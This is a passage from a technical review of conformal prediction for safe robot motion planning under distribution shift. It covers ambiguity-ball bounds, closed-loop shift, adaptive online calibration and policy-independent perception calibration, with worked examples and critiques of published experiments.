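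Coverage falls gradually if the engineer underestimates the radius. With a level of 0.93, chosen for a total-variation radius of 0.03, coverage is still at least 88% if the true distance is 0.05. With a KL radius of 0.05, it is still at least about 86.5% if the true divergence is 0.1. The calibration-conditional correction can also be added. For a thousand runs and δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality raises the level by 0.0387, so with a total-variation radius of 0.03 the engineer uses the 969th smallest error.

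### What an uncorrected bound can lose

An engineer may also keep the ordinary bound and calculate how much coverage the shift can cost. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, proved a limit on this loss that holds for any joint distribution of the runs. Write R for the list of all N+1 scores and R^i for the same list after the new score and the ith old score trade places. The lost coverage is at most

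(1/(N+1)) · the sum over i = 1, …, N of d_TV(R, R^i),

where d_TV is the total variation distance. If the runs are exchangeable, no swap changes the distribution and the loss is zero. For independent runs, each term is at most twice the distance between an old run and the new one. A distance of 0.03 therefore leaves a 90% bound with at least 84% coverage.

When all the old runs are independent draws from one policy, a shorter argument gives 87%. The bound q depends only on the old runs, and the probability that the new score falls within q is at most 0.03 lower under the new distribution than under the old. The theorem has a factor of two because it also covers dependent runs and mixtures of sources.

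The theorem is most useful for data from a mixture of policies, because it allows weights. Suppose an engineer has 500 runs from an early policy at distance 0.10 from the planned one, and 500 from a later policy at distance 0.02. With equal weights, coverage can fall by at most 12 percentage points. If each early run gets a tenth of the weight of a later one, that limit drops to 5.4 points, but the effective sample size also drops, from 1,000 to about 600. The engineer must fix the weights without looking at the data and, in the textbook version by Angelopoulos and colleagues, may not give any past run more weight than the new one. A rough idea of which runs are most relevant is enough to choose sensible weights, but a safety claim requires numerical limits on the distances.

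### Small movements of every run, large movements of a few

Total variation counts an error that grows by a centimetre the same as one that grows by ten metres. Wasserstein distances account for the size of the change by measuring how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The ∞-Wasserstein distance is the farthest that any of the probability has to move.

Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, combine the two ideas in a ball with two parameters, ε and ρ. A distribution belongs to the Lévy–Prokhorov ball if one can produce it by moving every old item by at most ε and then replacing at most a fraction ρ of them with anything at all. With ε = 0 this is the total-variation ball, and with ρ = 0 it is the ∞-Wasserstein ball. For a ball around the old scores, the largest possible quantile has a simple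 formula:

worst quantile = (old quantile at level 1−α+ρ) + ε.

In the worst case, a bound q has coverage F(q−ε) − ρ, where F(x) is the share of old scores no larger than x. As with total variation, the bound is trivial once ρ reaches α.

The delivery robot's error bound depends heavily on the choice of ball. Suppose its first recorded errors are roughly normal, with a 90% quantile of 0.6 metres and a standard deviation of 0.15 metres, and the new margin adds 0.15 metres to every error. An ∞-Wasserstein ball of radius 0.15 metres gives the correct bound of 0.75 metres. The KL divergence between the old and new errors is 0.5, so a KL ball requires the 0.99974 quantile of the original errors, which gives a bound of about 0.93 metres. The total variation distance is 0.38, well above α, so a total variation ball gives no finite bound.

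Suppose instead that nothing changes in 98% of runs, but in 2% a pedestrian turns round and walks back, causing an error of several metres. An ∞-Wasserstein ball would add those metres to the margin, whereas a Lévy–Prokhorov ball with ρ = 0.02 only raises the level from 0.90 to 0.92. If both changes happen together, the Lévy–Prokhorov bound is 0.77 metres. The Lévy–Prokhorov ball also contains distributions that have no likelihood ratio with respect to the old one. This suits a deterministic planner, because its new runs may contain actions the old planner never took.

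### Measuring the shift on scores

The distribution of whole runs can shift much more than the distribution of prediction errors. Suppose pedestrians used to pass the robot on its right and now always pass on its left, and the network predicts both equally well. The old and new runs have nothing in common, so the total variation distance between their distributions is 1, the maximum, while the distance between the score distributions is zero.

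Replacing each run by its score cannot increase the total variation distance or an f-divergence between two distributions, because any event about the score is also an event about the run. For a Lévy–Prokhorov ball, ρ stays the same and ε is multiplied by k, the most the score can change per unit of movement in the data. When the score is a prediction error, k can exceed 1, because moving a pedestrian's path changes both the true position and the predictor's input. It is therefore best to measure the radius directly on the scores.

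Measuring the gap between the old and new score distributions requires scores from the new policy. A standard inequality for distribution functions suggests that an engineer would need about 2,050 new runs to determine the gap to within 0.03 with 95% confidence, even if the old distribution were known exactly. With that many runs, the engineer could calibrate on them directly and wouldn't need the ball.

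A single ball also makes no use of partial knowledge about the shift. The balls of Cauchois and colleagues allow for any change in the joint distribution of situations and outcomes. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) separates changes in the mix of situations from changes in the outcomes within a situation, which makes the prediction sets smaller. A robot's designer who can predict which situations a new policy will lead to would then need a worst-case allowance only for how people respond in them.

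### A radius that depends on its own bound

In closed loop, the engineer must choose the radius before deployment, but the size of the shift depends on the policy that the widened bound produces.

For the delivery robot, let a margin of r add 0.25r metres to every error, so that the true quantile is T(r) = 0.6 + 0.25r as before. The engineer chooses an ∞-Wasserstein radius ε and deploys the margin 0.6 + ε. At this margin the errors have grown by 0.25(0.6 + ε), and the safety claim holds only if

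0.25(0.6 + ε) ≤ ε, which means ε ≥ 0.2.

A radius of 0.15 equals the shift at a margin of 0.6 metres, but it leads to a margin of 0.75 metres, where the shift is almost 0.19. A radius of 0.2 leads to a margin of 0.8 metres, which is also the true quantile at that margin. If errors grew by a metre or more for every metre of margin, no radius would be large enough, because each widening would add at least as much error as it covered.

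The check uses the slope of 0.25, which an engineer cannot learn from the first recordings. Without knowing the slope, the engineer must either find a radius that holds for every policy the planner might adopt or guess one.

### Radii from outside the loop

Hashemi and colleagues let the user specify the radius. Their method checks whether a system can reach an unsafe state when engineers have a simulator of the system but no equations for it. It trains a neural network to predict whole trajectories, computes the set of trajectories the network can output, and enlarges this set by a robust conformal bound on the network's error. A real trajectory then stays inside the enlarged set with probability at least 1−α, provided the real distribution of trajectories is within the chosen radius of the simulator's.

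Each trajectory receives a single score, its largest weighted error over all time steps and state variables. Dividing α among the steps instead would allow only a very small shift. With α = 0.05 and 20 steps, each step would have a failure probability of 0.0025, and a total-variation radius of that size would make every bound infinite. With one score per trajectory, the radius can be anything below 0.05.

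In this work the enlarged set doesn't change the controller, so there is no circularity. Redesigning the controller after seeing the set would introduce it. The radius is an assumption that can't be checked using the theorem.

Cauchois and colleagues try to estimate a plausible radius from the calibration data. They search for subsets of the data, such as all items whose features lie in a certain band, in which the ordinary bound covers too few outcomes. They then choose the radius that brings coverage in the worst large subsets up to 1−α. One version of the search samples many directions in feature space at random, and another regresses the scores on the features to find the direction in which errors grow fastest.

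The 2020 paper motivates its search for difficult subsets of the data with experiments on nine regression data sets that reweight the test data along the direction of greatest variation. Even small shifts often reduced the coverage of ordinary 95% intervals below 95%, sometimes far below. The paper describes its way of choosing the radius as heuristic. The method protects against future data that resemble a difficult part of the old data. But a planner with a new margin may cause behaviour that appears nowhere in the old data, so the search cannot find it.

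*When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) reduces the radius by moving the centre of the ball. It assumes the robot can observe a quantity, such as traffic density, that indicates how its surroundings have changed. A diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into realistic samples, learns how prediction errors depend on this quantity. During operation, the robot measures the quantity, generates matching synthetic errors and calibrates on them. The ball then has to cover only the difference between the synthetic errors and the real ones.

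They acknowledge that nobody can know the radius without prior knowledge. To obtain it, they propose either estimating the distance from a few real runs in the new conditions or calculating a limit from the diffusion model's error on held-out data. For conditions without data, they pool data from the most similar conditions they have seen, which assumes that errors vary smoothly between conditions.

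The calculated limit applies to the 2-Wasserstein distance, which measures the root-mean-square movement of probability, but the experiments use an ∞-Wasserstein ball, which limits the largest movement. Some probability can move far even when the root-mean-square movement is small. A 2-Wasserstein limit W still gives a Lévy–Prokhorov ball, because at most a fraction ρ = (W/ε)² of the probability can move farther than ε. If W is 5 centimetres and ε is 25 centimetres, ρ is 0.04.

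The experiments used ORCA, a simulator of agents that avoid collisions with each other. A vehicle shared a two-lane corridor with two moving obstacles. In all ten test environments, the obstacles moved slightly faster than in the original recordings, and their sideways goals differed between environments. The diffusion model was trained on five of these environments. When the vehicle planned only once, at the start, it frequently violated the safety constraint with bounds from one fixed set of recordings. Synthetic calibration without a ball also led to violations. Replanning at every step prevented many collisions even where coverage was poor, so a lack of collisions is weak evidence that a bound is valid. With either robust radius, the vehicle was almost always safe and the bounds met the 90% coverage target in all ten environments. Planning with 500 to 1,000 generated synthetic errors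 took just under half a second, longer than the simulated time step of an eighth of a second.

The researchers imposed all of these shifts from outside, and Rahaman and colleagues leave shifts caused by the vehicle's own behaviour to future work. The radius is either estimated directly or calculated from an estimated model error, and both methods use data from the new conditions. In closed loop, those data would have to come from the policy that the planner adopts after it is given the radius.

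### A radius that holds for every policy

The neural planner of Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming*, addresses the circularity directly. A car approaches a crossing, and a network predicts where a pedestrian will walk from an input x, which consists of the car's state, the pedestrian's state and the car's planned controls. Wang and colleagues assume that a change of policy causes only covariate shift, so the error distribution for a given input stays the same. They also assume that similar inputs have similar error distributions:

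d_TV(errors at x, errors at x′) ≤ L·|x − x′|

for some constant L, within each of the regions into which they divide the input space.

If a region has diameter Δ, any two inputs in it have error distributions at most LΔ apart. The errors in that region under any policy are a mixture of these distributions, so the mixtures produced by two policies are also at most LΔ apart. The planner can therefore use the old scores from the region at level 1−α+LΔ. The bound then holds for every policy, and the radius no longer depends on the margin.

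The planned controls determine the region, the region determines the bound, and the bound restricts the plan. The algorithm therefore uses two loops. The inner loop optimises the plan with fixed bounds, and the outer loop then looks up the bounds for the new plan. If the plan violates them, the planner returns to the last plan that satisfied its own bounds. Otherwise, it continues until the objective value stops falling noticeably or the new bounds are no smaller than the old ones.

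The proof derives this radius from L, but L is itself an assumption. Wang and colleagues suggest estimating it from operational data or deriving it from physical limits on how people move. They concede that L has to be very large when a pedestrian can switch abruptly from yielding to crossing. An estimate from old data also gives little information about inputs that the old policy rarely produced.

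Small regions are also hard to fill with data. With a horizon of ten steps, the input contains at least twelve numbers: nine planned speeds and the positions of the car and the pedestrian. Cutting the range of each number in half creates 4,096 regions, with an average of 49 of the 200,000 calibration samples in each, and cutting each range into quarters creates almost 17 million. The samples may also be overlapping windows of longer trajectories, which are not independent. And since a planner selects for small bounds, it will tend to choose regions where the calibration errors happened to be low. A calibration-conditional correction, with δ divided among the regions, would deal with this last problem.

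The tests used a simulator whose pedestrians react to the car according to a model that its developers had validated on real data. With a simple car model and one, five and nine pedestrians, the success rates over 200 runs were 99.5%, 99.5% and 100%. A planner that adjusts its bounds during operation achieved 97%, 92.5% and 93.5%. With one pedestrian, its car was also slower, at 9.6 metres per second against 12.5. With a more complicated car model, both planners succeeded in every run. The guarantee is much weaker than these results, since it allows a 15% failure probability at each time step and does not cover a whole run.

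A separate experiment varied L. With L = 0, which is ordinary conformal prediction within each region, about 3.5% of runs ended in a collision. Larger values widened the bounds and reduced collisions to 0.3%. But this amounts to tuning L by its results, and a value that works in one simulator may not satisfy the assumption elsewhere.

Wang and colleagues also varied the size of the regions. A larger region needs a larger correction under the theorem, but in the simulator the bound for fast driving still shrank as the regions grew, because plentiful data from slower, more predictable situations diluted the large errors. The larger correction was too small to offset this, and the collision rate rose.

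## Adjusting the bound online during operation, from 2021

Likelihood ratios and ambiguity balls both require the engineer to know something about the shift before the robot starts. Once the robot is running, it can soon measure the error of each prediction and correct its bound. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced a method that widens the bound after each miss and narrows it a little after each success. The share of misses then approaches the target for any sequence of data, including one that the controller causes.

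### A guarantee from arithmetic

At step t the bound is the (1−α_t) quantile of past scores, usually those in a recent window. When the outcome arrives, err_t is 1 if the score exceeded the bound and 0 otherwise, and the level changes to

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t).

Here α is the target miss rate and γ is a step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, a miss lowers α_t by 0.045 and a success raises it by 0.005, so nine successes cancel one miss. If α_t drops below 0, the bound is infinite. If it rises above 1, the prediction set is empty and any outcome counts as a miss.

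These two rules keep α_t between −γ and 1+γ. It moves by less than γ at a time. Below 0 a miss is impossible, so the next move is upwards, and above 1 a miss is certain, so the next move is downwards. Adding up the first T updates gives

α_{T+1} = α_1 + γ(αT − number of misses),

and therefore

(number of misses)/T − α = (α_1 − α_{T+1})/(γT).

Since α_{T+1} lies between −γ and 1+γ, the miss rate differs from α by at most (max(α_1, 1−α_1) + γ)/(γT).

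With α = α_1 = 0.1, γ = 0.05 and T = 1000, this is 0.95/50 = 0.019. The limit on too many misses, which matters for safety, is tighter. Because α_1 − α_{T+1} cannot exceed 0.15, there can be at most 103 misses in 1,000 steps. The method also forces at least 81 misses, however good the predictor is, because it keeps narrowing the bound until it misses. An engineer can avoid these forced misses by setting a minimum margin and capping α_t at 1, without losing the limit of 103.

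The proof contains no probabilities, so it holds even if pedestrians react to the robot. Suppose the delivery robot, whose errors have a 90% quantile of 0.6 + 0.25r when its margin is r, updates that margin once per run, starting from 0.6 metres. Its errors exceed this margin in more than 10% of runs, so α_t falls and the margin grows. With small steps it should settle near 0.8 metres, where the margin equals the true quantile, and the engineer doesn't need to know the slope of 0.25. The guarantee would hold even if no finite margin were large enough, because the method would compensate for finite margins that fail too often by switching at times to an infinite margin, which cannot fail.

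The step size γ determines how erratic the bound is. With γ = 0.05, three misses in a row take α_t from 0.1 to −0.035, and the bound is infinite for the next seven steps. Gibbs and Candès used γ = 0.005 in their forecasts of stock market volatility. The smaller step size makes the bound steadier but raises the limit on misses over 1,000 steps from 103 to 121.

### Where the misses fall

The guarantee limits how many misses occur, but not when. Suppose a robot reaches a crossing at every tenth step and travels along an empty pavement in between. Its errors are always larger at crossings. It arrives at a crossing with α_t = 0.1. Since 90% of past scores come from the pavement, the 90% quantile is a pavement error, and the bound fails at the crossing. Then α_t drops to 0.055 and the bound jumps to the size of a crossing error. After nine successes on the pavement, α_t is back at 0.1 when the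 robot reaches the next crossing, and the bound fails again. The miss rate is exactly 10%, but coverage at crossings is zero, and the bound is wide only on the pavement, where a smaller one would be enough.

The average doesn't give a probability of safety for a single run either. If runs last 20 steps and every tenth step is a miss, the bound holds at 90% of steps, but every run contains two misses. Updating once per run, with the run's largest error as its score, would limit the share of runs that contain a miss, but it still wouldn't give the probability that the next run contains one. A later approach, recalibrating between batches of runs, also works with whole runs.

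What composite claim can the method support? By the triangle inequality, the robot can come closer to a pedestrian than the safe separation b only at a step where the prediction error exceeds the margin, so every violation is also a miss. Over T steps, the share of steps with a violation is therefore at most

α + (α_1 + γ)/(γT),

provided that the planner finds an admissible plan at every step.

That condition is hard to meet, because no plan keeps a robot infinitely far from a pedestrian. If the engineer caps the margin at, say, 3 metres, misses can occur while α_t is negative, and the proof no longer holds. The robot therefore needs a fallback, such as stopping, that is safe whatever the pedestrians do.

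A stricter target makes the robot depend on this fallback even more. With α = α_1 = 0.001 and γ = 0.05, the formula allows only two misses in 1,000 steps, but a single miss would make the bound infinite for nearly 980 steps.

### Planning with delayed outcomes

Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues (2023) applied the method to model predictive control in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents*. The error of a prediction τ steps ahead can be measured only τ steps later, so they keep a separate level for each τ and update it with the error of the prediction made τ steps ago.

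The delay weakens the guarantee slightly, because up to τ − 1 predictions made before α_t drops below 0 may still turn out to be misses. The same arithmetic as before then gives τγ instead of γ in the numerator of the limit. For predictions ten steps ahead, at most 112 of 1,000 can miss, instead of 103. The safety claim needs only the one-step predictions, because the robot replans after every step. The longer-range predictions help it avoid positions from which no safe step exists.

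Dixit and colleagues tested the planner in a simulation of a drone avoiding a flying frisbee. A frisbee is hard to predict, but its flight does not depend on what the drone does. *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses the same predictor to build shields that block unsafe actions by a planner that cannot observe the full state. *Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation* (2026) develops multi-step coverage guarantees for controllers that update their model of the robot's dynamics as it moves.

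Tests without feedback were common in this literature. *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* (2023) notes that researchers had applied conformal PID control, a later variant of the online update, only to data that earlier predictions and decisions did not affect. The simulated crossing of Wang and colleagues (2025) was an exception, because its pedestrians reacted to the car. With the simple car model, the planner with online bounds succeeded less often there than the one whose bounds covered every policy.

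### Detecting a reaction in traffic

*Robust Conformal Prediction for Adaptive Motion Planning Among Interactive Agents* (Prashar, 2024), a master's thesis at TU Delft, also uses delayed errors, but to decide when to switch to a wider bound. Model predictive control steers a car through traffic. At each step, the planner compares the latest positions of the other vehicles with its earlier predictions. If the prediction error for a vehicle exceeds a threshold from the calibration data, the planner treats that vehicle as reacting to the car and widens the bound with a KL ambiguity ball.

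To choose the radius, Prashar assumes that interaction multiplies the old errors by a factor that depends on distance. With the thesis's settings, this factor is 1.25 at zero distance, 1.14 at eight metres and almost 1 at thirty. The planner estimates the KL divergence between the old errors and the enlarged ones and uses it as the radius. If the assumed factor were correct, the planner could multiply the old bound by it instead. The ball adds some protection in case the factor is wrong, but the coverage guarantee still depends on a radius calculated from that assumed factor.

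The tests used a traffic simulator in which the other vehicles follow a learned driving policy and react to the car. Prashar also changed their speeds by up to 20% and added new vehicles near the car every four seconds, so the car caused only part of the shift. The target was 80% coverage. With ordinary conformal bounds, coverage was 70% and the car was off the road or in a collision in 22% of time steps. The adaptive planner reached 77% coverage and failed in 16% of time steps. A third planner, which always used a very wide bound, had 93% coverage but failed in 24% of time steps, because with vehicles on both sides the car often had no feasible path and left the road.

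### Changing the shape of the region

*AdaptNC* (Tumu, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) adapts the score as well as the threshold. If wind pushes a drone to one side, a circle around its predicted position must be large to contain it, while a small region shifted downwind would be enough. Every 20 or 100 steps, depending on the test, AdaptNC fits a convex shape around the densest 90% of recent errors. Because the current α_t belongs to the old shape, the algorithm then reruns its updates on recent data with the new shape. It makes these updates with DtACI, a later method by Gibbs and Candès that runs several copies of the basic method with different step sizes and weights them by recent performance.

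One of the three tests simulates eight pedestrians who avoid each other, and the radius within which they react to one another gradually grows. Tumu and colleagues ran it with 50 random seeds for 6,000 steps each, with a coverage target of 90%. A fixed conformal bound covered 3.0% of outcomes, DtACI 80.0% and AdaptNC 91.6%. AdaptNC's regions were also smaller, at 43.6 square metres compared with 52.7 for DtACI. Without the rerun, AdaptNC's coverage was 87.9% and its regions averaged 73.5 square metres.

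Across the three tests, however, about a quarter of AdaptNC's regions and a fifth of DtACI's were infinite. If these shares apply to the pedestrian test, AdaptNC's finite regions contained the outcome about 89% of the time and DtACI's 75%. Tumu and colleagues suggest treating an infinite region as a signal to switch to a safe fallback controller.

DtACI missed 20% of the time, although a single copy with γ = 0.005 could miss at most about 10.4% of the time over 6,000 steps. Each copy counts its own misses, but the prediction region uses an average of the copies' levels, so the short proof of that limit doesn't cover it. AdaptNC's long-run guarantee needs further assumptions, in particular that the disturbances from the reruns average out to zero. The pedestrians in this test react to one another, but the prediction regions don't affect how anyone moves. The test measures how well the method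 recovers from a change in behaviour, not whether it can cope with a change that its own bound causes.

### Severity as well as frequency

The standard update makes the same adjustment after a near miss as after a disaster, which *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (Wu, Ong and colleagues, 2026) calls "severity-blindness". The paper replaces err_t with err_t(1 + βc_t), where c_t is the severity of a safety violation, from 0 to 1. The average of this larger loss still approaches α. Since every violation is also a miss (err_t = 1), the long-run frequency of violations is at most α, and their average severity, counting safe steps as zero, is at most α/β.

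Wu and colleagues replace the infinite margin with a limit M that no prediction error exceeds. They assume that the planner always has an admissible action, even when the margin is M, and argue that a recovery policy such as emergency braking or hovering provides one. But a robot that always has such an action could take it at every step and never violate the constraint. Under these assumptions, the method lets the robot trade a controlled amount of safety for better performance.

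The cost-aware method was tested on four control problems, each with 10,000 steps, changing dynamics and a task that pulls the system out of its safe set. On MountainCar, where an underpowered car drives in a valley, the standard method with α = 0.1 violated the constraint in 5.98% of steps and the cost-aware method in 1.53%. The cost-aware method also reduced average severity from 0.0038 to 0.0008, but its task performance was about 7% worse. The standard method with a stricter target of α = 0.01 did better than the cost-aware method on all three measures, with violations in 0.89% of steps, an average severity of 0.0002 and slightly better task performance.

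The correction can also be drastic. With the MountainCar settings, a violation of maximum severity would lower the level from 0.1 to about −0.91 and keep the margin at M for roughly 900 steps. None of the four problems includes other agents, so any closed-loop shift comes only from the states the controller visits.

### The case for a guarantee without a model of the shift

Defenders of online methods can reply that the alternatives need information that may not exist, such as overlap between the policies, a radius, or a limit on how fast errors can grow with the margin. If the engineer has to guess these, a stronger theorem may not apply to the actual robot. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) similarly argues that under arbitrary and unknown shift, the other extensions it discusses become unreliable, while the online method's weaker guarantee still holds.

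Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, go further and do without prediction sets. They adjust a number λ that sets how aggressively the robot acts, using

λ_{t+1} = λ_t + η(ε − ℓ_t),

where η is a step size, ℓ_t is a loss between 0 and 1, and ε is the target for its average. This lets the robot ignore prediction errors that don't affect its decisions, such as those about a pedestrian walking away from it. After t steps the average loss is at most

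ε + ((λ_1 − λ_safe)/η + K)/t,

even if an adversary chooses the data. *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors* (2024) combines the same rule with control barrier functions for several robots.

The bound requires that whenever the controller spends K steps at or below the cautious setting λ_safe, the average loss over those steps is at most ε. Lekeufack and colleagues acknowledge that such a setting may not exist and that finding one requires knowledge of the application. Their theorem assumes that the robot can be safe enough however people behave, without assuming anything about that behavior. This is the same fallback assumption as before, and it is often easier to check than a sensitivity or a radius. A slow robot in a warehouse can usually stop safely, but a car on a motorway can't.

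In their navigation test, a simulated robot crossed a scene from the Stanford Drone Dataset, a set of recordings of real pedestrians. The robot adjusted λ to keep its average distance from the nearest person to at least two metres. It crossed faster than a planner with adaptive conformal inference and avoided collisions if the step size was large enough, but it collided when the step size was close to zero. The recorded pedestrians could not react to the robot, and an average distance of two metres does not rule out a collision. A long-run average better suits another of their examples, a robot that picks objects from a conveyor belt whose speed the method adjusts. A failed grasp there does little harm, and the factory can accept a known proportion of them.

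## Calibrating the worst error over all states, 2024–2025

An online method can measure its errors only after the pedestrians have moved. Because furniture stays still, an engineer can measure a detector's errors before the robot enters service. The engineer places the robot's camera in a furnished room and compares the detector's output with the true positions of the chairs. If this is done for every place the robot might stand, the largest error does not depend on the robot's route.

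Dixit, Mei and colleagues turned this idea into a calibration method, PwC, in *Perceive With Confidence* (2024). Their four-legged robot, which has a depth camera, crosses a room full of chairs. A pre-trained neural network, 3DETR, draws a three-dimensional box around each object it detects, but these boxes may be too small or in the wrong place. Calibration determines how much to enlarge them. However, enlarging the boxes changes the robot's path and therefore its views of the chairs. Dixit and colleagues called this effect closed-loop distribution shift.

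### A score that does not depend on the route

Let A be the space that the chairs in a room really occupy, and B_s the union of the boxes that the network returns when the robot looks from state s. The nonconformity score of the room is

U = the smallest q for which A lies inside B_s enlarged by q, for every state s,

where enlarging by q moves every face of every box outwards by q. If the boxes are 20 centimetres short from most positions but 90 centimetres short from one corner, the room's score is 0.9 metres.

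Whatever route the robot takes, it visits some of the states in this definition, so

largest error along the route ≤ U.

This holds under π_0, π_q and any planner written later, because the distribution of U depends only on the rooms and the network. The rooms must therefore be exchangeable, but the states the robot visits within them need not be. For the delivery robot, the true quantile T(r) rose with the margin. With a policy-independent score, T is flat, so the first calibration still gives the right bound after the robot adopts it. The regional bounds of Wang and colleagues also held for every policy, but they relied on an assumed constant L. PwC takes the maximum directly, so it doesn't need L, provided that it checks every state.

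The paper's first proposition is a calibration-conditional guarantee. With probability at least 1−δ over the draw of the calibration rooms, the enlarged boxes contain every chair from every state in at least a fraction 1−ε of new rooms. The proof follows directly from the definition, because U is at most q exactly when the enlarged boxes contain every chair from every state. Dixit and colleagues used 400 simulated rooms with ε = 0.15 and δ = 0.01. The exact binomial rule then gives the 357th smallest score, whereas a marginal guarantee would need only the 341st.

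### From enlarged boxes to a safe walk

The resulting enlargement was 0.73 metres, which turns a chair half a metre wide into a block almost two metres wide. A few such blocks fill much of an eight-by-eight-metre room.

A filter recovers most of the lost space. If the bound holds in a room, it holds from all states, so any visible point outside the enlarged boxes in even one view must be free. After each view, the robot keeps an area of its map marked as occupied only if the new boxes also cover it, and it marks newly cleared space as free. The boxes differ from view to view, so their overlap shrinks quickly. In the simulations, a few updates cleared most of the room.

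The filter does not increase the probability of failure, because the score already covers all views in the room jointly. If each view had only its own separate 85% guarantee, the same filter would be dangerous, because one bad view could permanently remove a chair from the map. The calibration ignores objects that the camera cannot see from a given state, so the robot treats the space behind an obstacle as unknown and stays out of it.

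The second proposition applies this result to a planner. A safe planner, in the paper's sense, keeps the robot inside known free space and rejects any action that would lead to an unavoidable collision. It must know the robot's state, and the obstacles must not move. If the enlarged boxes contain all the chairs, the free space contains none, and the robot cannot hit one. The collision probability is therefore at most ε. This claim has the same two parts as the pedestrian planner's, but its statistical premise holds for all policies at once, so an engineer can retune or replace the planner without calibrating again.

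The probability is over rooms, so a robot that works in one room for a year gets a single draw. If the bound holds in that room, every walk is safe, but if it fails, the guarantee does not limit how often the robot will collide.

### Tests among chairs

In the physical tests, the robot crossed 30 different layouts of four to eight chairs. PwC was safe in 90% of them, against a target of 85%. The comparison method, CP-avg, used conformal prediction to limit the misdetection rate averaged over rooms and states. Its enlargement was only 0.02 metres. It misdetected free space in every trial and collided in half of them. (An appendix gives the two enlargements as 0.75 and 0.05 metres for the simulations.)

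Thirty trials are too few to confirm the target precisely. A robot with a true safety rate of 76% would do at least this well about one time in twenty. The theorem also does not strictly apply, since the calibration rooms were simulated and held one to five chairs. The result is encouraging partly because the enlargement still worked in rooms that differed from those used for calibration.

The contrast with CP-avg is less informative about closed-loop shift than it looks. CP-avg permits errors from 15% of states. If a robot takes ten views and each fails independently with that probability, at least one fails in

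1 − 0.85^10 ≈ 80%

of trials, even when the robot visits exactly the states that the calibration assumed. PwC differs from this baseline both in covering all policies and in covering a whole walk. To separate the two effects, one would calibrate on the largest error of each run under the starting policy, the usual score in the trajectory methods, and then change the policy. The experiments have no such baseline.

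A simulation in 100 new rooms comes closer to isolating the shift. When the robot cannot see its goal, the planner picks an intermediate goal at the edge of the known free space, weighing the cost of reaching it against the distance that would remain. Dixit and colleagues multiplied the weight on the remaining distance by ten and changed nothing else. The last column gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the states the robot visited and the states sampled for calibration.

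| Method | Weight | Misdetections | Collisions | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP-avg | 1 | 54% | 14% | 2.09 |
| CP-avg | 10 | 64% | 2% | 2.72 |
| PwC | 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.48 |
| PwC | 10 | 2% | 0% | 2.04 |

For CP-avg, misdetections rose while collisions fell. A trial counts as a misdetection if the planner's free space overlaps any part of any chair, but a collision also requires the robot to walk into that part. With the new weight, the robot took different paths, which evidently crossed the areas wrongly marked as free less often. If the trials were independent, chance could explain the ten-point rise in misdetections but hardly the drop in collisions.

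Collision counts alone would have been misleading. With the original weight, CP-avg collided in 14% of rooms, which met the 85% safety target, but its map was wrong in more than half of the rooms. When the researchers placed a single chair on the straight line between start and goal, CP-avg no longer met the target. PwC limits the misdetections themselves, so its guarantee doesn't depend on the planner's route.

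### What a divergence of 2 would cost

An ambiguity ball would be a hopeless way to cover shifts of this size directly. With the KL formula for the worst coverage in a ball, 90% coverage at a radius of 2 requires a calibration level β for which

0.9·ln(0.9/β) + 0.1·ln(0.1/(1−β)) = 2.

The solution has 1−β ≈ 8 × 10^(−11), so the bound is allowed to fail on fewer than one calibration item in ten billion, and a finite bound needs more than twelve billion items. Even at PwC's 85% target, the failure level is about 10^(−7) and the engineer needs about ten million rooms, while PwC used 400.

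This comparison overstates the difficulty, because the divergence was measured on states, while the ball only has to cover the shift in scores, which may be far smaller. Suppose the calibration states are spread evenly over the room and the robot spends its time evenly over one eighth of it. The divergence is then ln 8, or about 2.1, even if the views from that eighth are ordinary. Any robot that follows a path instead of wandering over the whole room will produce a figure of this kind, as PwC's runs did. The figures show that the visited states differed substantially from the sampled ones, but they don't measure how much larger the errors became.

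### The states between the samples

In practice, "every state" meant 2,000 sampled configurations. If these are positions spread evenly over the 64 square metres, neighbours are about 18 centimetres apart. The planner builds its paths from the same samples, but the robot takes new images as it moves and may not be at a sampled point when it does. The guarantee therefore depends on an unverified assumption that the error between samples is no worse.

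Yang, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Perception-Based Control under Stochastic Sensor Uncertainty using Conformal Prediction*, had closed this gap with an assumption about smoothness. They calibrate at each point of a grid. If the sensor reading changes by at most L_p per unit of movement, and the position estimate by at most L_q per unit of change in the reading, then the error at any state is at most

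(largest bound on the grid) + (L_p·L_q + 1)·d

with probability 1−α, where d is the greatest possible distance to a grid point. If L_p·L_q is 5 and d is 10 centimetres, the second term adds 60 centimetres. The same device could extend PwC between its samples, but a detector may lose a half-hidden chair after a tiny movement, so the constants could be enormous. *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control* (2021) had earlier derived an error bound that is uniform over states, without conformal prediction, for kernel regression and a system that can sample its states densely.

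The bound of Yang and colleagues applies to any state but covers each one separately. The randomness comes from sensor noise in one known environment, and each control update is another chance for the bound to fail. The guaranteed probability that it holds for m updates is (1−α)^m, which is only about 61% for α = 0.01 and 50 updates. PwC avoids this decline by using the maximum error over all sampled states of a room, so a single event covers them all.

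Sampling becomes harder still when the robot's map depends on the order of its views. Sundarsingh, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps*, consider a robot that must keep, for example, one metre from trees and three from cars. It fuses successive images into a grid map that assigns each cell a probability for every label. Since each probability depends on all the earlier images, the researchers take the maximum over paths instead of states:

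score = the largest value of 1 − (probability given to the true label), over all cells, times and paths.

The calibrated map keeps every label whose probability is at least one minus the bound, and the planner assumes the one that requires the most distance. If the planner finds no path to the goal, the robot explores until the sets of possible labels are small enough for the planner to find one.

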